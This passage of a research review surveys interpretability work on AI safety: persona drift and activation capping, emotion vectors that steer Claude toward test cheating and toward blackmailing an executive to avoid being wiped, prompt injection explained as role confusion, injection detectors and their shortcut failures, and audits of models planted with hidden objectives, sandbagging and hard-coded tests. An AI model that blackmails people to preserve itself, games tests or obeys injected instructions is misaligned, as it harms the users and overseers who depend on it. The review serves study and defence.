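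They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The roles were arranged along it in nearly the same way in any two of the models, with a correlation above 0.92. The default Assistant was close to the consultant end. The researchers computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activation of all the fully played roles from that of the default Assistant.

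To see how the reading changes in conversation, the researchers had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns apiece. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them steadily away from it, although none of the simulated users was trying to make them misbehave. The content of a user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (it accounted for 53–77% of the variation), but it hardly predicted the size of the change from the previous reply (10%). In other words, a model's position depended more on the latest message than on its previous position. In one conversation, a prompt had cast Qwen as a dealer in inside information, and a run of practical questions brought it back to the Assistant's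 range. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

A model's distance from its usual Assistant character roughly predicts how often it will give harmful replies. The researchers opened 2,750 conversations in different roles and followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The distance measured on the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies on the second, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful replies. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful replies. A reading close to the Assistant is therefore fairly reassuring, but a distant one shows only that the model has left its usual character, and an overseer should then check which character it has adopted.

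The axis added little as a means of manipulation. Prompts from an existing collection that assign the model a harmful persona already raised the rate of harmful replies from 0.5–4.5% to 65.3–88.5%, depending on the model. Steering away from the Assistant on top of these prompts raised the rate only slightly, perhaps partly because it had little room left to rise, and strong steering lowered the quality of the text. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful replies, and in most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

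The researchers then turned this into activation capping, which acts only when the reading falls below a floor. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the readings they had collected, close to the Assistant's average. On Qwen and Llama, the two models they capped, harmful replies to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some settings raised them a little.

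The 60% fall is large but relative. If the uncapped rate is between 65.3% and 88.5%, a capped model still gives harmful replies to about 26% to 35% of the prompts. The researchers also chose the layers and the floor by their scores on these same prompts and tests, so the benefit might be smaller on a fresh set. None of the four tests covers fiction or role-play, but requests for a particular literary voice moved the models away from the Assistant, which suggests that a cap could make their writing duller.

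Capping helped in longer conversations too. In one, Llama gradually took on the role of a devoted companion to a simulated user in distress and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap on, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. Lu and colleagues don't claim that these replies were the best possible. All the users were simulated, and the study didn't include the largest commercial models or any model trained to reason at length.

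### Desperation, calm and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model than any of these. They derived 171 emotion vectors from short stories, then checked that the vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one check, the user reports taking some amount of a painkiller. When the researchers changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, the emotion readings changed too.

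The researchers then tracked the "desperate" vector while the model tried to write code that would add up lists of numbers within a time limit that no honest method could meet. The reading was low at first and rose each time the tests failed. It was high when the model noticed that the numbers in each test list were evenly spaced, so a formula for such lists would pass the tests but give wrong sums for other lists. The reading fell after the formula passed the tests.

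That single transcript doesn't establish how often an alarm based on desperation would be right. Tests also fail in many honest programming sessions. The evidence that desperation causes the cheating comes from steering. Without steering, the model used the trick in 30% of runs. When the researchers added the desperate vector at 5% of the size of a typical activation, the model cheated every time. Subtracting the vector at the same strength stopped the cheating. Adding the calm vector also stopped it, and subtracting that vector made the model cheat in every run. Across seven impossible tasks, with steering at up to twice this strength, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with desperation suppressed to about 70% with it increased.

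The text from the desperate runs showed no clear emotion. Someone reading the model's reasoning could have seen the trick, but no sign that anyone had altered the model's state. Taking away calm was easier to notice because the model began to interrupt itself and write in capitals.

The blackmail test put the model in charge of a fictional company's email. From the messages it learned that it was about to be wiped, and that the executive who could prevent this was having an affair. Without steering, the model sometimes blackmailed him and sometimes decided that no reply was necessary. At a strength of 5%, steering had these effects:

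| Change to the activations | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| More desperation | 72% |
| Less calm | 66% |
| Less desperation | 0% |
| More calm | 0% |

Other emotions show why a developer couldn't simply turn down the bad ones. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot reduced it, because the enraged model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with. Measured by blackmail alone, this would have looked like an improvement. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model confidently explained why it was ethical. Adding calm prevented blackmail and cheating, but adding calm, love or happiness made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting any of the three made it harsh. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model normally disagreed politely, but with enough of the "loving" vector it called this a gift.

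Steering also changed the model's stated preferences. The researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then ranked the activities by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. An auditor who interviewed a model about its preferences could not tell from its answers that it had been steered.

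Developers can use the same readings to check their own training. Compared with the base model, the finished Claude had higher readings for brooding and gloomy emotions and lower readings for playful and enthusiastic ones. The shift was similar for neutral and upsetting questions (a correlation of 0.90). It may be a side effect of training the model not to flatter people. A general change of mood like this would be hard to measure from the replies alone.

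The blackmail and cheating results are strong evidence of cause and effect, because the prompt stayed the same and only the activations changed. However, they come from one closed model in staged situations, and the company that owns the model ran the experiments. Outsiders can try the method on open-weight models but cannot check the figures for Claude.

### Steering compared with a plain instruction

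Anyone can tell a chatbot to act as a lawyer, so a vector that makes it do so is useful to a manipulator only if it works better than the instruction. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) compares the two methods for six occupational roles on Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

A vector made from a lawyer's answers to legal questions might represent only legal vocabulary and not the role. The researchers therefore asked every role the same questions, most of them from other roles' fields. They then subtracted the activations for the model's ordinary answer to each question from the activations for the role's answer. They gave a role's own field and the other fields equal weight in the final vector. When they repeated the procedure 30 times for each role, the vectors hardly varied. Each was closer to the average for its own role than to the average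 for any other, even for roles as similar as a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law.

By these standards, the vectors were excellent for reading but mediocre for steering. Adding a vector without a prompt raised the share of answers fully in role by at most 22.8 percentage points on Qwen and 7.0 on Llama. At best, this matched a written role prompt on Qwen, and it fell about 20 points short of one on Llama. Combining the prompt with a weak vector beat the prompt alone by 5.0 to 7.8 points when the answers stayed coherent. Steering did not make the role last longer. Over 30-turn conversations, Qwen slipped out of a steered role about as fast as out of a prompted one, and on Llama the steered role was weaker than the prompted one throughout.

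Llama's vectors passed the same tests as Qwen's but barely changed Llama's behavior. An auditor can therefore reliably read something the model represents and still learn little about how to control it. A manipulator who extracts a clean vector may likewise find that it has almost no effect.

These results support the view that steering adds little to prompting, but occupations are an easy test for prompts because developers don't train chatbots to refuse to play a lawyer. Steering should have more of an advantage for behaviour that a model resists when asked for it openly, such as blackmail. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues provide no evidence either way on such behaviour. The only comparison that comes close is Lu and colleagues' work on harmful personas, in which written prompts had a far larger effect than steering.

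### The order of questions

The experiments so far measure a model's character at a given moment. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, tried to calculate in advance when a model's output will turn from good to bad. Their paper appeared in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), an earlier version, sets out the mathematics.

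They start from attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each earlier word counts when it chooses the next one. Let B be the average activation for good answers to some question, such as that the Earth is round, and D the average for bad ones, such as that it is flat. Each earlier piece of the conversation, P, favours whichever of the two it is more closely aligned with. The model starts with good answers if the conversation as a whole favours B. But each good word then becomes part of the conversation too, and if B happens to be more closely aligned with D than with itself (B · D greater than B · B), every good word pulls the model a little further towards the bad answer. The number of good words before it tips is roughly the initial lead divided by the amount lost with each word:

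n* = Σ (P · B − P · D) exp(P · B / T) ÷ [(B · D − B · B) exp(B · B / T)]

The sum covers every earlier piece of the conversation, the exponentials represent how much attention each piece gets, and T is a constant that depends on the model's design. The result is rounded up, and a negative result means the model tips immediately.

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with two-number activations. A neutral question is A = (0.4, −0.3), the good answer is B = (0.8, 0) and the bad answer is D = (0.9, 0.5). The question favours the good answer by 0.32 to 0.21, but each good word favours the bad one by 0.72 to 0.64. With T set to 1, inserting some other content C into the conversation has these effects:

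| Conversation so far | Value of the formula | Good words before tipping |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2.0 | 2 |
| A, C, C, A, where C = (0.2, 0.2) leans towards the bad answer | 0.14 | 1 |
| A, C, C, A, where C = (−0.2, −0.2) leans away from it | 3.3 | 4 |

The formula can therefore be used both to give warning of the tipping point and to change when it occurs. A developer can add content that delays it, and a user can add content that brings it forward.

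The demonstration that order matters used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, before chatbots had modern post-training. According to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, the researchers asked it about vaccines, hurting others and self-harm, and its replies were acceptable when the question "Are vaccines bad?" came first and worrying when it came last. The short formula doesn't fully explain this, because it is a sum, which has the same total in any order. Order can still matter because the model's replies differ and then become part of the conversation. The longer equation from which Johnson and Huo derive the formula also includes time.

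Johnson and Huo tested the formula more widely. The early version covers six models with 124 million to 410 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. A rule that always predicts immediate tipping would have been right in 13. They report that their accuracy is very unlikely to be luck, but the probabilities they give are for tossing a coin. A method that is right 13 times in 18 on average would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time, so the evidence that the formula beats the simple rule is fairly weak.

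The published version adds a seventh model. The formula was right in 19 of 21 cases according to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*, and in 18 of 19 according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue*. The second count probably leaves out two borderline cases, as one of the early version's counts does. The formula has trouble with negation because it compares activations, which are similar for "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is not flat".

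Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield who had no part in the research, told Live Science that the work was like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug. According to UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses*, he also objected that the formula leaves out safety training, the main protection in modern systems. Johnson replied that advanced models work on the same mechanical principles and that the tests included models with billions of weights. In the early version, he and Huo accept that training can move good and bad answers far enough apart to prevent tipping on a given subject, but they expect new subjects or hostile prompts to make tipping possible again.

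The researchers could not test this on ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies don't give outsiders access to the models' activations. Instead they point to a 2025 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which sent 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. The rate varied with the subject and with repetition, which is consistent with the formula but also with many other explanations.

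### What takes white-box access and what does not

All the readings and steering in these experiments required access to the model's activations, which a remote user of a closed chatbot does not have. Such a user could exploit only the results that work through text.

| Result | Who can apply it directly | What a remote user could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors and the toxic persona feature | Whoever holds the weights | Very little, unless the user can also supply training data |
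| Drift from the Assistant | Anyone, by choosing what to talk about | Which kinds of conversation loosen the default character |
| Capping along the Assistant Axis | Whoever runs the model | Nothing that helps to remove the cap |
| Steering with emotion vectors | Whoever holds the weights | A reason to try putting the model under pressure, with no measured benefit |
| Occupational role vectors | Whoever holds the weights | Nothing, since a written prompt does as well or better |
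| The order of questions | Anyone, by trial and error | The idea of rearranging questions, shown on GPT-2 |

Drift is the most useful of these to a remote user, because Lu and colleagues found it in all three of their models and in ordinary-looking conversations. Measuring it took white-box access, but a user can cause it just by chatting with the model. But people were writing persona prompts that worked most of the time before anyone had located the Assistant Axis, and none of these experiments compared users who knew the findings with users who did not. The evidence that these findings help overseers is stronger. Capping removed more than half of the harmful replies that persona prompts produced, and persona vectors picked out training data that a reader had judged harmless.

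## Experiments on how models tell who is speaking

A conversation's role labels are supposed to determine how much authority each piece of text has. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured whether a model's activations reflect these labels and found that writing style affects the activations much more than the labels do. Text that reads like a user's request produces activations typical of a real one, even when it is labeled as tool output. The researchers call this role confusion and argue that it explains why prompt injections work.

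### Training probes on identical text

A probe trained on ordinary chats to identify conversation roles could score well by learning style alone, because label and style are correlated in those chats. Text labeled as the user's tends to read like questions, while text labeled as the model's reasoning tends to read like analysis. If the probe learned only style, researchers could not use its readings to determine what the labels do.

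Ye and colleagues therefore kept the text constant. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave 1,250 examples, or about 1.28 million tokens. A probe could then tell the five copies of a passage apart only by the label's effect on the activations. Some models always write their reasoning before their reply, so the researchers also added random filler text to prevent the probe from using position to identify the label.

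Ye and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to estimate the probability that each token belongs to each role. "Userness" is the probability for the user role, and "CoTness", from "chain of thought", is the probability for the model's own reasoning. They used a probe only if it could identify the labels on neutral text held out from training and the roles in real conversations, which its training data did not include.

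### Style against label

The researchers began with a short conversation about growing tomatoes, produced by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran it through the model three times, changing only the labels between runs.

| Labels on the conversation | Average CoTness of the reasoning-style text |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| User labels on everything | 85% |

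With correct labels, the user's messages averaged 3% CoTness and the assistant's replies 5%, so the probe separated the roles well. When the reasoning appeared under a user label, its CoTness stayed at 85% and its userness was only 2%. CoTness should have collapsed if labels controlled the model's internal representation.

The probe had learned only how labels change activations, yet style alone produced a high reading. A label and its matching style must therefore shift the activations in overlapping directions. A probe trained on ordinary chats could not have shown this, because it might have learned to detect the style itself.

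Because a single conversation is weak evidence, the researchers also tested four open-weight models on 200 conversations with real users' messages. They measured the userness of those messages under the correct label, then under a tool label, the label an injected command has when it reaches an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions).

| Model | Userness under a user label | Userness under a tool label | Toolness under a tool label |
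|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88% under the wrong label. Text in the assistant's style was affected even less, keeping 85–98% of its "assistantness". Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. But the tool label lowered userness by 3 to 12 points, so the boundary seems to exist, though weakly.

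In gpt-oss-20b, position mattered more than style for the system role. The researchers removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens in. Unlabelled text at the start scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system message scored about 5%. This could explain why system prompts have less influence as they get longer. In 160 cases where the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, the balance between the system and user readings predicted which instruction would win with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for length.

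### From role confusion to successful attacks

To connect the readings with behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send a private file to an outside address. The instruction stayed the same, but the text around it varied, and so did the instruction's userness. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The rate rose almost steadily in between, and the researchers could measure userness before the agent wrote anything.

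Some types of surrounding text might make attacks more effective and raise userness only as a side effect. In a regression that controlled for the broad type of surrounding text, userness still predicted success. A ten-point rise in userness multiplied the estimated odds of success by about 1.8. The 1,000 attempts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they reused 212 variations and ten web pages, all on one model.

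It is also weaker evidence of cause than the experiments on desperation and cheating, in which Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the activations. Ye and colleagues changed the text, so something else about it could have raised both userness and the success rate. Steering the activations along the user direction without changing the text would be a more direct test.

Even so, role probes give overseers information that a model's replies don't. A model can resist an injection because it represents the text as data from a tool, or because the request resembles an attack it met in training. An ordinary safety test can't distinguish the two, since both produce the same refusal. But a model that relies on familiar patterns is likely to miss new attacks. It may also mistake a legitimate request for an attack, such as when a user asks it to upload a file. A developer could use role probes to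 check whether a new defence has improved the model's representation of roles or only taught it more patterns.

Manipulators can also use the idea, without probes or any other access to a model's internals. Ye and colleagues used it to design an attack that succeeded about 60% of the time across six models that refused nearly all the same requests when asked directly. Four of those models were closed, so limiting who has the access needed for steering doesn't protect against this attack. This is fairly direct evidence that a theory of how models work internally can help someone choose words that defeat a safeguard.

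It is harder to say how much the research helped. The attack relied on the hypothesis about roles and used no internal readings, so someone who had only watched chatbots behave might have thought of it. The researchers compared it with plain requests and with published results for standard attacks, but not with what a skilled person could achieve in the same time without the theory. They cite work in which human attackers succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect safety scores. The theory may therefore save experts effort without enabling them to do anything new. All six models tested also date from 2025.

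Ye and colleagues raise another possibility, which they did not test. If the boundaries between roles are weak, the enthusiastic tone of a product page might spread to the shopping assistant that reads it and make the assistant more likely to recommend the product. The page would contain no command, so a detector trained to find injected instructions might miss it. Sellers could then manipulate users through the model with text alone, and could test thousands of versions of a page, probably legally, to see which sold best.

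### Detecting an injection and detecting that it worked

A mismatch between a text's label and its internal reading might serve as an alarm. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested a related alarm and four others on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The five detectors measure different things:

- PIShield is a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
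- The J-lens detector looks for concepts related to attacks, using a general tool that translates activations into words.
- Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved from the user's task to the outside text.
- The role probe follows Ye and colleagues' method but measures how closely the outside text resembles system text.
- The exposure probe, from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, predicts whether the latest tool result contains an injection.

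Each model received 2,000 prompts that contained an injection and 1,000 harmless ones in the same format. Another language model classified 800 of Qwen's responses and 569 of Gemma's as having carried out the injected instruction. The table gives each detector's AUROC for telling injections from harmless prompts, with successful and unsuccessful injections scored separately.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
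|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey argue that a blatant injection is easy for both the detector to spot and the model to refuse. A subtle one may leave little trace of anything suspicious and still shape the response. Attention Tracker does well on successful attacks because it measures how much the outside text contributes to the answer, which is closer to the actual harm.

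An overseer who looked only at overall scores could therefore choose the wrong detector. PIShield has by far the best overall AUROC on Gemma, 0.935 against 0.707 for Attention Tracker, but Attention Tracker does better on the injections that worked. A high PIShield reading may even be a mildly good sign, since it often accompanies an attack that the model then refuses.

Another 2026 study, BASIS (Gupta and Tembey), also distinguishes the presence of an injection from its success. Its detector identified whether a prompt contained an injection with a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on six models. Among prompts that did contain one, the same score predicted whether the attack succeeded with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953.

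Gupta and Tembey adapted every detector to a single prompt format, so their table does not show how the original methods rank. The J-lens detector also used part of the model's response, so it could not have blocked an attack before the model began to write. The researchers had also replaced some failed attacks with altered versions that succeeded. These replacements make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector could have done well on Gemma by responding to whatever the alterations had in common. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where the same split between detectors appears, so they are unlikely to explain all of the split.

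### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

An injection can succeed even when the model's activations and written reasoning contain signs of the danger. Dong and colleagues studied this in eight open-weight models, ranging in size from Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion weights) to Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). The models worked as agents in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, where some tool results contained injections. The researchers trained probes to detect the injections from the activations just before the model responded.

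The best exposure probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on kinds of task, attack and system prompt that were all absent from the training data, while random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59. Herrmann and colleagues' planning and verifying vectors failed this comparison with random directions. Probes also worked on the base versions of two of the models, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945, which fits the claim by Marks and colleagues that pre-training gives models many of the patterns auditors need.

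The researchers then took 634 moments at which the probe had correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B, and had another language model classify what Qwen3-8B wrote and did next:

| Response to the injection | Share of the 634 cases |
|---|---|
| The reasoning recognised the risk, but no effective defence followed | 47.0% |
| The reasoning never discussed the risk | 30.9% |
| The reasoning rejected the instruction and the action was safe | 22.1% |

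In almost half the cases, the reasoning named the danger, so a reader might have expected a safe action. In nearly a third, the activations indicated danger but the reasoning didn't mention it. A probe helps most in these cases.

These proportions are for Qwen3-8B, the most vulnerable of the eight models, in two of the hardest settings. The largest models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, followed injections only 0.4% and 1.5% of the time in the researchers' wider tests. But injections were about as easy to detect in their activations as in those of the vulnerable models. An auditor who can clearly detect an injection in a model's activations has therefore learned very little about whether the model is safe.

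Dong and colleagues also investigated what the probes were detecting by comparing their readings with the models' answers to questions about 128 possible explanations. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond, which is close to role confusion. For the three models that followed injections least often, it was a risk that injected instructions would influence the model's own next step. The plain statement that a prompt-injection risk was present was not the best match for any model. A model may resist better when it connects the injection with what it is about to do, but a pattern across eight models cannot establish that.

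As a defence, the researchers inserted a short passage about injections at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's reading passed a threshold. They compared this with inserting the passage at every turn, and with adding a written safety reminder to every tool result, which requires no access to activations. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded and the second is the share of ordinary tasks the model completed.

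| Model | No defence | Written reminder | Passage at every turn | Passage when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |

The inserted passage was mainly responsible for stopping attacks, since it was about as effective without the probe. The probe kept the passage out of ordinary tasks, which raised completion by 7 to 15 points. Reading the activations clearly improved security on the two weaker models in this table, but hardly at all on Qwen3.5-27B, where the written reminder did almost as well as the probe-triggered defence.

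The probes also kept working when an automated attacker rewrote injections until they succeeded, with AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. However, that attacker was trying to fool the agent, not evade the probe. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the probe or the defence against attacks optimised directly against them.

A probe on Qwen3-8B could also detect injections in conversations produced by other models, about as well as probes on those models could. An overseer of a closed model could therefore run a small open-weight model on the same conversations and probe that one. This would show whether the text contained an injection, but not whether the injection was influencing the closed model.

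### Shortcuts

A probe, like an averaged direction, can pick up an irrelevant difference between its two sets of training examples. This is called shortcut learning, and a probe can have a high AUROC despite it.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text. The probe distinguished website screenshots with malicious instructions on a banner from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. They then kept the banner's position, font and colour but changed its content. The probe scored banners of meaningless letters about as highly as malicious ones (AUROC 0.489), but it easily distinguished a malicious banner from a plain coloured rectangle (0.990). So it had mostly learned to detect a banner with writing on it. It may also have learned a little about meaning, because it ranked malicious banners above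 harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.718.

Li and colleagues also tested injections hidden in a page's text and in tool output. The probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771 on these, while four simple facts about each step, including the length of the prompt, separated the attacks perfectly. That perfect score is partly artificial because one of the four facts was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, which a monitor in real use would not know. The study was also small, covering one model and 80 browsing sessions, with only 20 in the final test, and the researchers added these checks after seeing the 0.998. But any developer could easily repeat the check with altered banners.

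A probe can also learn which dataset an example came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all. Most of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time.

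Researchers usually train a probe on part of every dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on the others, and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912, and across four models the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Probes trained without one set of attacks on agents caught 98.9% of those attacks on Llama-3.1-8B but none on Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none eliminated the drop. Removing the directions that identified the dataset made detection slightly worse, apparently because they overlap with the directions that distinguish attacks.

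The role probes avoid the most obvious shortcuts, because Ye and colleagues trained them on identical text and controlled for position. The exposure probes are more open to doubt. Dong and colleagues tested theirs on unfamiliar attacks and found that larger training sets narrowed the gap between training and test scores, which suggests less reliance on shortcuts. But their main test compares tool results with and without an injection and doesn't include harmless inserted instructions, the kind of comparison that exposed the problem in Li and colleagues' probe. When Gupta and Tembey fitted exposure probes to two models and applied them to a new prompt format, the overall AUROC was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma, well below the range that Dong and colleagues reported. The change of models may explain some of the difference.

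Probes can still outperform detectors that read only text, even under Fomin's stricter test. At similar rates of false alarms, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 53.1% of injections hidden in outside content, compared with 27.4% for LlamaGuard, a widely used text-based safety filter. LlamaGuard did much better on openly harmful requests, catching 97.4% to the probe's 64.7%. At that setting, the probe wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a thousand contained a hidden injection, the probe would raise about 70 false alarms for every injection it caught.

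## Audits of models with hidden faults

Probes test for a fault that someone has already named, but in an alignment audit the auditor has only a model and must find out what, if anything, is wrong with it. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults, so nobody can tell how many an audit missed. Researchers get around this by training a fault into a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. If some auditors can read the activations and others see only the replies, the difference in their success shows how much reading the activations helps.

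### The model with a hidden objective

Anthropic ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's secret concerned reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted the secret. They first trained the model on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless preferences, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

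Anthropic wanted to know whether teams of researchers could discover a model's hidden motive from its replies alone or with access to its internals. Noticing one odd habit, such as the chocolate, was not enough. The teams had to find the single motive behind dozens of such habits, which was to please reward models by exploiting their known errors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried without knowing the motive, and three found it. Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and no team can repeat the test once it knows the answer.

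AI agents can repeat the auditing game as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same model and tools for chatting with it, searching its training data and reading its internals. The agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning.

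Those two tools may have served much the same purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fake Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on data without them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way to search for incriminating documents. With a real model, such documents might be extremely rare or absent.

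A separate game tested for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the replies alone were not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Questioning a model can evidently fail, but that doesn't show that reading its internals would succeed.

### Fifty-six planted faults

For a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 faults. The faults include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, trying to make users emotionally attached to the model, and praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

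The researchers planted each fault in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing how a fictitious model, PRISM-4, had behaved in evaluations, and then told these models that they were PRISM-4. At first many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method used only example replies without a confession, while a tougher method, KTO, also penalised confessions. The researchers made 56 models in total, one for each combination of the 14 faults, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them.

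The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table compares that baseline with the average for five tools that use the model's activations. These tools included a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations).

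| How the model learned the fault | How it learned not to confess | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Examples only | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Examples only | Success stayed at about 34% |
| Invented documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 points |

White-box tools helped most where the task was easiest, and otherwise made no difference or did harm. Steering the models towards honesty had the lowest success rate of these tools, 22.3%. Steering often produced confessions of misconduct unrelated to the model's real fault, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. A confession obtained by steering is therefore poor evidence on its own.

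The three best tools, which succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of runs, did not need the model's activations. Each used a second language model to write varied prompts that took the target out of its usual role, for instance by having it continue plain text or write the user's next message. Although these tools are called "black-box", they need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, so a remote user of a closed chatbot may not be able to use them.

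Results for individual models are less one-sided. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder that pointed it towards features about regulation, and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the black-box tools reached 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. When asked to write the user's turn, however, that model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the hidden behaviour.

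Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In a comment on the earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, a reader complained that their agents had also missed hard-coded test answers and sandbagging on research, which were among the more dangerous faults on the list. A stronger auditor might get more out of the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

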